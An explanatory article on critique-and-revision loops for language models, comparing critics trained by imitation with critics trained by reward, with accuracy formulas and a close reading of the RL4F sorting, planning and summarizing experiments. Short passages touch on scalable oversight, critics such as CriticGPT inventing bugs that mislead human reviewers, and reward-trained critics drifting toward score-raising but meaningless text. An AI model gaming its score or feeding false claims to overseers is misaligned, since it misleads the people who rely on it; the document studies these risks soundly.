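# Why critiques learned by imitation can mislead a language model that revises its answers, and how critiques trained on reward avoid it

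## How a model revises its answer after a critique, and two ways to train the critic

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a large amount of text. Its first answer to a question is often wrong or incomplete. One way to improve the answer is to have a person or a model write a critique, a few sentences in ordinary language on what is wrong. The first model then reads the critique and writes a new answer. Researchers call this loop self-refinement, even when the critique comes from outside the model.

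A revised answer is sometimes worse than the original. A critique can describe an error that the answer does not contain, and a model that acts on it may make a correct answer wrong. How often this happens depends a good deal on where the critique came from and, if a model wrote it, on how that model learned to write critiques.

### One pass through the loop

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple task, sorting words into alphabetical order. In one example, the words are "mug, greek, book, house". The first attempt is "book, greek, house", which is in the right order but one word short. The critique is "The word mug is missing." The model then gets the original words, the attempt and the critique together, and should produce "book, greek, house, mug".

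The critic writes the critique. The reviser is the model that makes the first attempt and later revises it; papers also call it the task model, the generator or the actor. In this example, the critic is a program that Akyürek and colleagues wrote, not a person or a language model. The program damaged some correctly sorted lists by moving, replacing, removing, repeating or adding a word, and attached a stock sentence describing the damage. It left most lists intact and attached a no-change critique, "The list is correctly sorted." A critic needs no-change critiques as much as corrections because many first attempts are already right.

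In a later exchange in the same study, GPT-3, the OpenAI model that served as reviser, had sorted twelve words correctly. A critic that had learned from the program's examples responded, "The word melted is placed in an incorrect position." GPT-3 then moved "melted" in front of "juices", which put the list out of order. A critique that assumes an error that isn't there is a false-premise critique. It can lead the reviser to make a right answer wrong, whereas a critique that overlooks a real error usually leaves a wrong answer wrong and only wastes some computing time.

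The correction rate is how often a wrong first answer becomes right after revision, and the breakage rate is how often a right first answer becomes wrong. Papers sometimes report the correction rate as a share of the answers that were wrong at first and the breakage rate as a share of those that were right at first, and sometimes report either one as a share of all answers. A reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which share was used.

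A critic must therefore judge whether the answer is right and give advice that the reviser can use. *Critique-RL* (2025) calls these abilities discriminability and helpfulness. In the code-writing system from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), every critique covers both, with an analysis of the program's strengths and weaknesses, suggestions for improvement, and a final verdict of correct or incorrect. The loop stops once the verdict is "correct". A critic can be good at one job and poor at the other, so its judging accuracy (how often its verdict is right) must be measured separately.

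Any experiment with critiques also needs a direct-revision baseline, in which the reviser gets a second try without a specific critique. Akyürek and colleagues replaced the critique with the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They also gave GPT-3 worked examples in which some answers needed no repair, so that it could leave an answer unchanged. This baseline can be hard to beat. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did better than direct revision when they sampled several model-written critiques and picked out the good ones. But according to Akyürek and colleagues, the largest model in that study gained more from direct revision than from its own critiques.

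### One model or two

In the strict form of self-refinement, a single model writes an answer, critiques it and revises it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) did this without any training, using a separate prompt for each step and repeating the critique and revision up to four times. When asked to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

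The same method barely improved answers to school mathematics problems. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the critic's failure to recognise errors, and reported that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. ChatGPT's first answers were right about 75% of the time, so if both figures describe the same problems, at least three quarters of the wrong answers received this feedback.

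A model that misses a mistake while answering may well miss it again while critiquing the answer. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this circularity in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that improve models through language. They report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, and that in one study reasoning improved when a separately trained critic wrote the critiques instead.

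Many studies therefore train a separate critic and leave the reviser as it is. This is also practical, because the reviser may be a commercial model that outsiders can query but not retrain, and a critic can be far smaller. The critic in *RL4F* had about 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Akyürek and colleagues found that only the largest version of GPT-3 could make use of a critique, but smaller models can now do so. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used revisers of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

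### Training by imitation and training by reward

The simpler way to train a critic is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example critiques. Each example contains a problem, an attempted answer and a critique of that answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the critique more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this kind of training as imitating preselected examples, with an update for every token. The examples may come from people, as in the work of Saunders and colleagues, from a program, as in the sorting task, or from another model. A critic trained this way is called a supervised critic.

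During training, this procedure never gives the critique to the reviser or checks what the revised answer would have been. In the sorting task, "The word mug is missing" and "The word book is missing" differ in only one word out of five, but the reviser depends on that word to know what to fix. Imitation treats it as one token among several, so a critic that has learned the sentence pattern thoroughly but the choice of word badly can still match its examples quite well.

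The other way is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and earns a point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. Over many rounds it learns to heat the room when it is cold, without being shown any examples of correct switching.

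In each round of reward training, the critic reads the problem and the first attempt and writes a critique. The reviser, whose parameters stay fixed, then writes a new answer. A scoring rule compares this answer with the known solution or, for a computer program, runs it against tests. The critic's parameters are then updated to make critiques followed by high scores more probable and those followed by low scores less probable. In the sorting task, a perfect list scores 1, and the score falls with the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the list. A revision that still lacks "mug" scores 0.75. If the critic faults a correctly placed word and the reviser moves it, the critique receives a lower score.

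Lambert notes two features of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known use of reinforcement learning on language models, that also matter for training a critic. The score applies to the whole response, not to each token, and the model also learns which responses to avoid. In contrast, a supervised critic is trained only on critiques it should copy.

The score still only approximates what the designers want, and a model can learn to raise it in ways they would not welcome. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without this penalty or something like it, a critic might drift towards text that happens to lead the reviser to higher-scoring answers but makes little sense to a human reader. Akyürek and colleagues looked for this kind of drift and found little.

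In practice, the two methods are used in sequence. Akyürek and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both started with imitation and then used reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues explain that only a small fraction of the possible critiques of a program lead to a successful revision, so a critic without the imitation stage would rarely earn a reward to learn from. When such a study compares a supervised critic with a reward-trained one, it is usually comparing the same model before and after the second stage.

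The score can also be based on human ratings of the critique itself, rather than on a revision. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI's CriticGPT to find faults in computer code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in programs and then rate several critiques of each, trained a second model to predict the ratings, and rewarded the critic according to those predictions. The reward therefore measured how good a critique looked to an informed person, not whether a reviser would have fixed the program.

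### Four sources of critiques

The critiques in these studies come mainly from four sources.

A person may write the critique for the specific answer being revised. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example. A model drafts a detailed description of a video, a trained annotator writes down what is wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model revises. If the new description still has mistakes, the annotator amends the critique and the model tries again until the description is accurate. The final critiques are therefore more strictly selected than first drafts, because each one has led the model to an accurate revision.

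A critique may also be one that a person wrote about an earlier output. MemPrompt, a 2022 system, stores such critiques and, when a new case arrives, retrieves one from a similar case. The retrieved critique may not fit the new case. For example, "The word mug is missing" was true of one list but would make no sense for almost any other. Tayal and colleagues warn more generally that mistakes in poor memory entries carry over into later work.

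The remaining two sources are the supervised critic and the reward-trained critic. (Untrained models that write critiques on request, as in *Self-Refine*, are a case apart.)

Findings about one of these sources of critiques do not carry over to another. If a reviser improves when it reads critiques that people wrote about its own answers, the result shows only that it can use good critiques, not that any model can write critiques as good. If a supervised critic fails, critiques in general may still be useful, since the same reviser may do well with a better critic. Retrieved critiques are the easiest to confuse with another source, because papers may accurately describe them as human feedback. Such a critique can mislead the reviser even if the person who wrote it was skilled.

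### Critiques as a means of oversight

Much of the interest in critiques comes from the problem of scalable oversight, which Saunders and colleagues describe as how people can give models useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. They proposed having a model point out flaws for a person to check, assuming that confirming a flaw, such as a bug, takes less work than finding it.

OpenAI now relies on a version of this. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems write more code than people can review thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that an AI reviewer examines every code change proposed inside the company. She defined scalable oversight as ensuring that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

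False-premise critiques undermine this arrangement because the person relying on the critic is assumed to struggle to judge the work alone. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that bugs invented by their critic, CriticGPT, could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Their contractors caught some of these invented bugs. They often deleted comments CriticGPT had suggested, and contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone. When a critique goes straight to a model that revises the answer, no person can remove false claims first.

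Jin and colleagues tested how much a weak critic could help a stronger model. A model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised the answers of one with 14 billion on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A question counted as solved if any of four tries was right. The larger model solved 74.8% without critiques and 77.3% with them. Then they looked for a critique that had earlier turned a right answer wrong and attached it to all four first attempts, and the figure fell to 68.2%. On a test of following instructions, even critiques chosen in this way left the larger model well above its score without any (81.6% against 72.3%). In that comparison, however, the model without critiques never got to revise, so some or all of the gain may be what it would have achieved by revising directly.

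## When a critique raises or lowers accuracy: a formal account

A round of critique and revision corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often each happens and how many answers were right at the start, so the same critic can help one model and hurt another.

### The accuracy formula and the break-even point

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Let k be the chance that a right answer is still right after revision, so that 1 − k is the breakage rate as a share of the right answers. Let f be the correction rate as a share of the wrong answers. The answers that are right in the end are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the reviser repaired:

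accuracy after revision = a·k + (1 − a)·f

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived this formula for models that revise without outside help. Revision repairs a share (1 − a)·f of all answers and breaks a share a·(1 − k), so it pays only if (1 − a)·f is larger than a·(1 − k). Solving for a gives

a < f / (f + 1 − k)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. A model whose initial accuracy lies below it gains from revision, and a model above it loses.

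Xie and colleagues use the same quantities in a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The two states are "right" and "wrong", and each revision is one step. To simulate weak critiques, they set k = 0.7 and f = 0.15, which puts the break-even point at one third. Their model started at 10% accuracy and rose to 20.5% after one revision. In the experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the word lists correctly before any critique. A critic with the weak critiques' rates would lower this to about 50%. For strong critiques, Xie and colleagues set k = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The break-even point is then 75%, and a model at 63.7% would rise to 68.2%.

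Xie and colleagues concluded from their simulation that even weak critiques help, but that conclusion depends on the low starting point. Their simulation also used an imperfect checker to pick the best of several attempts, which can recover a correct answer after a later revision has made it wrong. The figures above were calculated without a checker.

The condition can also be written as f / (1 − k) > a / (1 − a), a form that Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, and Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, reached independently. The required ratio of correction rate to breakage rate grows quickly with initial accuracy. At an initial accuracy of 75%, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the breakage rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high, so if revision breaks more than about 5% of the right answers, accuracy falls even if the critic leads to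 the repair of every wrong answer.

Measured rates show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues asked eleven models school mathematics problems, then asked each question again. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solution to an arithmetic problem and had it solve the problem afresh. Neither experiment used a critic, but the same accounting applies. The table's first three rows come from Yang and colleagues and the last two from Reitich, and the break-even values are calculated from their figures using the formula.

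| Reviser and what it received | Right at first | Right answers kept (k) | Wrong answers repaired (f) | Break-even point | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, the question again | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the question again | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, the question again | 95.7% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 99% | 95.9% |
| Mistral, a solution by Llama 3.2 | 34.6% | 94.2% | 80.4% | 93% | 85.2% |
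| Llama 3.2, a solution by Mistral | 83.8% | 72.8% | 39.5% | 59% | 67.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers than Llama 3 8B did, but it still got worse because its initial accuracy was above its break-even point. Qwen2.5 72B corrected very few wrong answers but changed almost no right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose slightly. Llama 3.2 corrected two in five of its wrong answers, but its accuracy fell by 16 points.

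Readers can't calculate k and f from a paper that reports only accuracy before and after revision. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The model could have corrected anywhere from none to all of the nine answers that were wrong at first, a correction rate of 0 to 100%, so it changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

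The condition can also help decide whether to revise at all. Reitich estimated k and f on two sets of arithmetic problems and predicted that revising would lower Llama 3.2's accuracy at every level of difficulty in a third set. Leaving the answers alone kept accuracy at 84.9%, whereas revising all of them would have cut it to 64.9%. Both figures are averages over the three possible choices of the third set.

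### Where repeated revision settles

If k and f stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards the break-even point from either side. At that point repairs and breakages cancel. With the weak critic's values, a model that starts at 10% goes to 20.5%, 26.3% and 29.5% over three rounds, on its way to 33.3%. A model that starts at 63.7% goes to 50.0%, 42.5% and 38.4%, on its way to the same 33.3%. Writing T for the break-even point, accuracy after t rounds is

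T + (k − f)^t · (a − T)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. The initial accuracy does not affect the final level, and each round multiplies the gap to that level by k − f (0.55 for the weak critic). They estimated k and f from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds on eight models and eight sets of questions. When they changed the initial accuracy artificially, the models still ended at about the same level.

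All of these tests used models that revised without an outside critic, a limit that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If a loop with a critic stops as soon as the critic marks an answer correct, the model won't revise a right answer that has passed this check, so the formula overstates the long-run damage.

Constant rates are also a simplification, since some wrong answers are much harder to repair than others. Suppose the reviser has a 30% chance of repairing each answer in one half of the wrong answers and can never repair the other half. The correction rate is 15% in the first round. Every repaired answer comes from the repairable half, so the rate falls to about 12% in the second round and keeps falling. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. Reitich tested whether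 an answer's history matters once its present state is known. The two-state model worked well on average, but for one group of problems its estimate of a transition probability was off by 13 percentage points.

The rates also vary with the reviser's strength. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% initial accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, both less accurate on the test, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. A strong model has fewer errors left, and those may be the hard ones. It also has more right answers to lose, and its lower correction rate leaves fewer gains to offset those losses.

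Even the order in which a model reads its material can change k and f. When Reitich shuffled the four candidate answers that a Qwen 2.5 model had to choose among, the estimated correction rate rose from 25.5% to 34.9% and the breakage rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. A pair of rates therefore describes a particular reviser, prompt, set of problems and source of critiques, and researchers cannot simply reuse it in another study.

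### What each kind of training maximises

The critic influences k and f through the critiques it writes, which depend on what its training rewards. Let x be the problem, y the first answer, c the critique and y′ the revised answer. The critic assigns a probability p(c | x, y) to each critique c, and R(y′) is the score of the revised answer, for instance 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

Imitation training maximises the average of log p(c | x, y) over the example critiques. Reward training maximises the average of R(y′), where the critic samples c from p(· | x, y) and the reviser reads x, y and c and writes y′.

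The imitation objective includes neither y′ nor R, so it penalizes a plausible but harmful critique no more than any other departure from the example. Take a correctly sorted list whose example critique is "The list is correctly sorted." Two critics each give this sentence a probability of 0.8. One puts the remaining 0.2 on "The list is in order" and the other puts it on "The word melted is placed in an incorrect position." Both get the same imitation score, log 0.8. But if the false claim leads the reviser to spoil the list 40% of the time and the other two critiques never do, the expected accuracy score is 0.92 for the critic that sometimes makes the false claim and 1 for the other.

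The argument does not show that imitation must do harm, because a critic that copied excellent examples perfectly would write excellent critiques. But real critics copy imperfectly, and imitation training does not penalize errors more heavily when they damage answers.

The averages also cover different data. Imitation averages over the example set, whereas reward training averages over critiques that the critic generates, usually of answers that the reviser generated. Supervised training might therefore never include the critic's own typical mistakes.

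Imitation and reward training update the critic in more similar ways than their goals suggest. Reward training is close to imitating the critic's own attempts, with each attempt weighted by how well the reviser did with it. Akyürek and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used policy-gradient methods, which in their simplest form adjust log p(c | x, y) for each critique the critic tries, in proportion to the resulting revision's score. Training usually subtracts an average score first, so critiques with below-average results become less probable.

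### When claiming an error pays

Before giving advice, a critic has to decide whether to claim an error. The following rule applies the accounting above to a single answer. It does not come from any of the papers cited here.

Suppose the critic, having read an answer, gives it a probability q of being right. Assume that a no-change critique leaves the answer exactly as it is. The chance of a right final answer is then q. If the critic claims an error instead, the chance is q·k + (1 − q)·f, where k and f now refer only to revisions that follow such a claim. Claiming an error is better only if

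(1 − q)·f > q·(1 − k)

which is the same as q < f / (f + 1 − k). The break-even point for a whole set of answers has become a cut-off for each one. With k = 0.6 and f = 0.3, the critic should claim an error only if q is below 0.43. An answer that is slightly more likely wrong than right, with q = 0.45, is better left alone.

Under this rule, a critic that judges answers more accurately can improve the results even if its advice is no better. With k still at 0.6 and f at 0.3, assume that 63.7% of answers are right before revision. A critic that claims an error in every answer lowers accuracy to 49.1%. A critic that gives equally useful advice but claims an error in only 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones raises it to 67.7%.

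Reward training pushes a critic towards this rule, because complaints above the cut-off lower the average score. The critic can learn the rule without calculating q, k or f, by becoming less likely to complain about the kinds of answer where complaints have led to worse results. But the cut-off depends on the score, and a score that counts repairs but ignores breakages would push the critic to complain more often.

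Imitation instead trains the critic to match the frequencies in the examples, since that maximizes the average of log p. If 30% of the answers that look a certain way were wrong, and every wrong one has a complaint in the examples, the ideal supervised critic complains about such answers 30% of the time. With k = 0.6 and f = 0.3, it should never complain about them, because q is 0.7. Sampling complaints at the copied frequency lowers the expected accuracy on these answers from 70% to 64.3%. Always choosing the more probable type of critique would avoid this loss, but it would put the cut-off at q = 0.5 regardless of how the reviser responds to complaints.

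The share of example answers that contain errors also matters. Suppose half of them do, but only one in ten of the reviser's answers does. If the errors look alike in both sets, an answer that would be 40% likely to be right among the examples is about 86% likely to be right when it comes from the reviser. A critic that has learned the frequencies in the examples will criticize such answers far too often.

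There is some indirect evidence that models pick up such frequencies. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B four worked examples of revision and varied how many kept a right answer and how many repaired a wrong one. More examples of keeping raised k and lowered f. These examples were in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters, so the result only suggests what training a critic would do. Over-representation of errors cannot be the simple explanation in the sorting task, because Akyürek and colleagues left most of their example lists intact.

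Urging a model to look for errors can lower its accuracy. When Yang and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B's mathematics answers, instead of just repeating the question, the share of wrong answers it corrected (f) rose only from 44.9% to 47.9%, while the share of right answers it kept (k) fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. From an initial accuracy of 71.0%, the formula gives 69.1% after this revision, compared with the 78.1% the model reached when they repeated the question. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that some methods made many corrections and still scored poorly, while its own methods scored higher with fewer corrections.

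The assumption about no-change critiques holds by design if the loop stops after such a critique. It may fail if the reviser writes a new answer anyway. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 no critique and asked it to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them (8%). If, after a no-change critique, the reviser keeps right answers at a rate k₀ and repairs wrong ones at a rate f₀, the condition becomes (1 − q)·(f − f₀) > q·(k₀ − k). Right answers are then less safe after a no-change critique, and a complaint has to leave more answers right than a no-change critique would have.

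### Proposed mechanisms and what each predicts

The formula shows how much harm a pair of rates implies, but it doesn't explain why a critique produces those rates. Researchers have several possible explanations, which predict different changes in k and f. More than one may apply at once.

A false-premise critique of a right answer lowers k but doesn't affect f. If such critiques cause most of the harm, the losses should be largest where most first answers are right, and should vanish in an experiment that sends the critic only wrong answers. The losses should also shrink if the critic gets better at judging whether an answer is right, even if its advice on wrong answers stays the same.

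A critic may also recognise that an answer is wrong but blame the wrong part of it. Then f should fall below the rate for direct revision, because the reviser uses its second try to change a passage that was correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* offers some support. When models received their own guesses about where the error lay, the correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for the Claude model. Noticing errors was also barely related to repairing them. GPT-3.5 noticed 81.5% of its errors and repaired 26.8%, while the Claude model noticed 10.1% and repaired 29.1%.

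Some remarks are true but useless, such as advice to check the arithmetic when the real fault is a misread question. If the critic offers only such remarks, k and f should match those of direct revision, and replacing the critique with "Improve the answer." should make no difference. Accuracy can still fall below its initial level, because even a bare request to revise turns some right answers into wrong ones. Extra text can increase the number of these errors. When Reitich added material written by Mistral to the request to revise those 357 working programs, the number of broken programs rose from 28 to 100. The experiment does not show whether false statements in the added material or mere distraction caused the increase, and it included no failing programs that the material might have helped to repair.

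Akyürek and colleagues suggest another reason their supervised critic failed. They used a program to generate the errors in the example lists, and GPT-3 does not necessarily make the same errors. If this explanation is right, the critic should do well on new examples from the same program and badly on the reviser's real answers. Training it by imitation on critiques of real answers should also remove much of the harm, without rewards. The explanation is plausible for the sorting task but does not cover every case. Xie and colleagues trained their supervised critic on critiques of programs the reviser had written, and it still often led the reviser to turn correct programs into incorrect ones.

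The fault may lie partly with a reviser that accepts critiques too readily. If so, the same critiques should produce different breakage rates in different revisers, and an instruction to doubt the critique should raise k. It would probably also lower f, because a reviser that resists false criticism may resist true criticism too. Yang and colleagues saw this trade-off when they encouraged Llama 3 8B to trust its answers. Averaged over three tests, k rose from 90.9% to 96.2% and f fell from 29.3% to 14.6%. No critic took part, so these figures measure only how readily the model changes its answers in general. The trade-off can be avoided. When Yang and colleagues trained models on examples of both keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones, k and f were both higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.

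Finally, the critic may be weaker than the reviser. The harm should then grow with the gap in ability, and a larger critic should reduce it even if the training method stays the same. Reitich's exchange of solutions fits this prediction, as the weaker Mistral hurt Llama 3.2 and the stronger Llama 3.2 helped Mistral. Xie and colleagues tested the prediction with untrained critics that could read the results of running each program. They concluded that critics less capable than the reviser typically make it worse, but their figures are mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter reviser solved 9% fewer problems and a 32-billion-parameter reviser solved the same number. With a 14-billion-parameter critic, the 32-billion-parameter reviser solved 30% more. The worst result, a drop of 33%, came from a critic and a reviser that both had 7 billion parameters. The percentages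 are all multiples of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh, which suggests that each reviser had initially solved only about ten problems, so a single problem could change a result by about ten points.

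## The 2023 experiments on sorting, planning and summarizing

The claim that imitation can produce a harmful critic and that reward training can repair it goes back to *RL4F*, which Akyürek and colleagues presented in July 2023. They kept GPT-3 fixed as the reviser and trained a much smaller critic for it. In the sorting task, GPT-3 got 63.7% of the lists right at the first attempt. Its accuracy was 38.9% after it revised them with the supervised critic's advice, and 66.1% with advice from the same critic after reward training. The drop to 38.9% is still one of the largest that a supervised critic has caused.

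### Three tasks and the origin of their critiques

The sorting lists had 3 to 12 words from a vocabulary of 43,000. The program described earlier produced 40,000 examples for the imitation stage. Reward training used another 10,000 lists, progress checks used 1,000 and the final test used 1,000. GPT-3 made the first attempts at sorting these additional lists. No person wrote any of the sorting critiques, and even the "gold" ones, which Akyürek and colleagues used to estimate the best achievable result, were stock sentences.

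The planning task used critiques written by people. In *Interscript*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) had a model with 11 billion parameters write step-by-step plans for everyday goals, such as going to see an alligator, and paid annotators to point out mistakes. Their pilot study of 30 plans found about two mistakes per plan, but they asked each annotator to report only the most serious one, so even an accurate critique could leave other mistakes unmentioned.

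Tandon and colleagues also included "distractor" critiques, which came from a different plan and should have led to no change. Akyürek and colleagues removed these and kept 253 examples for training, 45 for validation and 169 for testing. Each remaining example paired a faulty plan with a real complaint, so the planning critic had no examples of when to leave a plan alone, and the test could not show whether it would leave one alone.

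The summarizing task used 14,230 training examples and 2,658 test examples from the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues. Each consisted of a passage, a question about it, a model's answer and a person's critique of that answer. People had written the planning and summary critiques about outputs in the datasets, so when GPT-3 received the gold critiques, it must have been revising those outputs rather than its own answers.

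GPT-3 learned to use critiques from worked examples in its prompt. The prompt had six examples for sorting, three for planning and only one for summarizing, because the long passages left no room for more. GPT-3 wrote a new answer when sorting or summarizing, but when planning it proposed a single edit, which could insert a step, remove one or change the order.

### How reward training changed the critic

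The critic was T5-large, an openly available language model. In the reward stage, the score for sorting was the inverse Levenshtein distance described earlier, which is 1 for a perfect list.

For planning and summarizing, the score was the mean of three ROUGE measures, which compare the revision with a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. These measures are quick to compute, which matters when training needs thousands of scores, but they don't measure meaning. In one example summary, the model wrote that a man was betrayed by his father Bill, when Bill was his friend. The correct and false sentences differ by one word, so their ROUGE scores are nearly the same.

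Akyürek and colleagues updated the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A second network estimates what score to expect at each point in the critique. The advantage A is, roughly, how far the actual result exceeds that estimate. Let r be the probability of a token under the updated critic divided by its probability before the update. PPO maximises the average of

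min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. In the sorting experiment ε was 0.2. Suppose the critic gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the revision then scored better than expected. The update would raise that probability, but the objective offers no further gain beyond 0.12. Many small steps are safer than a few large ones here, since each batch of critiques gives only a noisy indication of what helps GPT-3.

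The critic also paid a KL penalty. Akyürek and colleagues took their training software from Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, who subtract the penalty token by token. Added up over a critique c with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the quantity to maximise becomes

R(y′) − β · Σ log( p(cₜ) / p₀(cₜ) )

Here p is the critic's current probability for a token, given everything before it, and p₀ is the critic's probability for the same token before reward training. *RL4F* started reward training from the supervised critic, so the penalty discouraged the critic from departing far from the language of the example critiques. The weight β is adjusted automatically during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target.

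Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, rewarding it according to a sentiment classifier. Without the penalty, the model easily reached high rewards, but its text was much less natural as measured by another language model.

### The sorting results

The table gives the share of lists that were exactly right and the mean inverse Levenshtein score. Akyürek and colleagues did not report correction or breakage rates, so the last column gives the minimum values that the totals imply.

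| Critique that GPT-3 received | Exactly right | Mean score | Minimum effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempts) | 63.7% | 0.91 | |
| From the supervised critic | 38.9% | 0.82 | 39% of right lists broken |
| Retrieved from another case (MemPrompt) | 57.8% | 0.89 | 9% of right lists broken |
| "Improve the answer." (direct revision) | 65.9% | 0.92 | 6% of wrong lists repaired |
| From the reward-trained critic | 66.1% | 0.92 | 7% of wrong lists repaired |
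| Gold | 75.9% | 0.94 | 34% of wrong lists repaired |

With the supervised critic, the share of right lists fell by 24.8 points, from 63.7%. If GPT-3 repaired no wrong lists, it broke 39% of the right ones. It probably broke more, because any repairs would have had to be offset by further breakages. If it repaired a tenth of the wrong lists, for instance, it broke 45% of the right ones.

Reward training raised the result by 27.2 points, but much of that could have come from learning when not to criticize. A critic that always wrote "The list is correctly sorted" would have scored about 63.7%, a gain of 24.8 points, provided GPT-3 then left the lists unchanged. Akyürek and colleagues evaluated critiques only by the revised answers and didn't report how accurately either critic judged the lists, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from fewer false complaints and how much from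 better advice.

The reward-trained critic leads direct revision by 0.2 points, or about two lists in a test of 1,000. Each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the test does not distinguish the critic from the instruction "Improve the answer." Akyürek and colleagues also called the two about equal. GPT-3 produced the first attempts at a temperature of 0.5, which adds some randomness, and the revisions at a temperature of 0. That difference alone might have made both kinds of revision slightly better than the first attempts.

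For comparison, Akyürek and colleagues also fine-tuned an older GPT-3 model on the sorting task, with no critique or revision, and it sorted 55.3% of the lists correctly. They pointed out that their method did better while training far fewer parameters. But their reviser was a different model, so the difference doesn't isolate the benefit of critiques.

Repeated revision gave the reward-trained critic a slightly clearer advantage. When Akyürek and colleagues ran the loop several times, the number of correctly sorted lists rose by up to seven, which would be less than one percentage point on a test of 1,000. Further rounds of direct revision gained nothing and occasionally scrambled a list that was already in order. The loop did not stop after a no-change critique, so the critic had to recognise each finished list again in every round.

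### Self-critique and retrieved critiques

GPT-3 did worst when it had to write the critiques as well as the revisions. Akyürek and colleagues gave it three worked examples of how to criticise a sorted list, then had it critique and revise its own attempts. Only 21.6% of the lists were correct afterwards, so it had introduced errors into at least 66% of the lists it had first sorted correctly. When a later model, text-davinci-002, did both tasks, its accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.6% (the initial figure is from the appendix; it is 63.7% in the main results).

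The prompt may have contributed to this failure. Two of its three worked examples contained errors, but only about a third of GPT-3's real attempts did, so a model that copies frequencies from its prompt would report errors too often. One of the worked critiques also wrongly advised moving "whimsical" to the end of a list that included "zestful". The examples showed the critic only the attempt, not the original words, so it could not detect missing words. The result is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-3 could have done with a better prompt.

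The retrieved critiques came from a modified version of *MemPrompt*, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) designed for questions that GPT-3 misunderstood. If a user asked for a word similar to "good" and GPT-3 gave one that sounds similar, the user could explain that "similar to" refers to meaning. The system stored this explanation and added it to later questions of the same kind. The share of word-relation questions that GPT-3 understood correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Madaan and colleagues assumed that similar inputs lead to similar errors and warned that an incorrect retrieved critique could cause a mistake. Their system therefore ignored stored critiques that were not similar enough to the new question.

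That assumption makes little sense for sorting, because two lists may share several words without GPT-3 making the same mistake in both. Akyürek and colleagues also replaced MemPrompt's learned search method with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they have in common. So the fall to 57.8% shows that critiques of other lists can make results worse, but it is little evidence of how MemPrompt performs on the tasks it was designed for.

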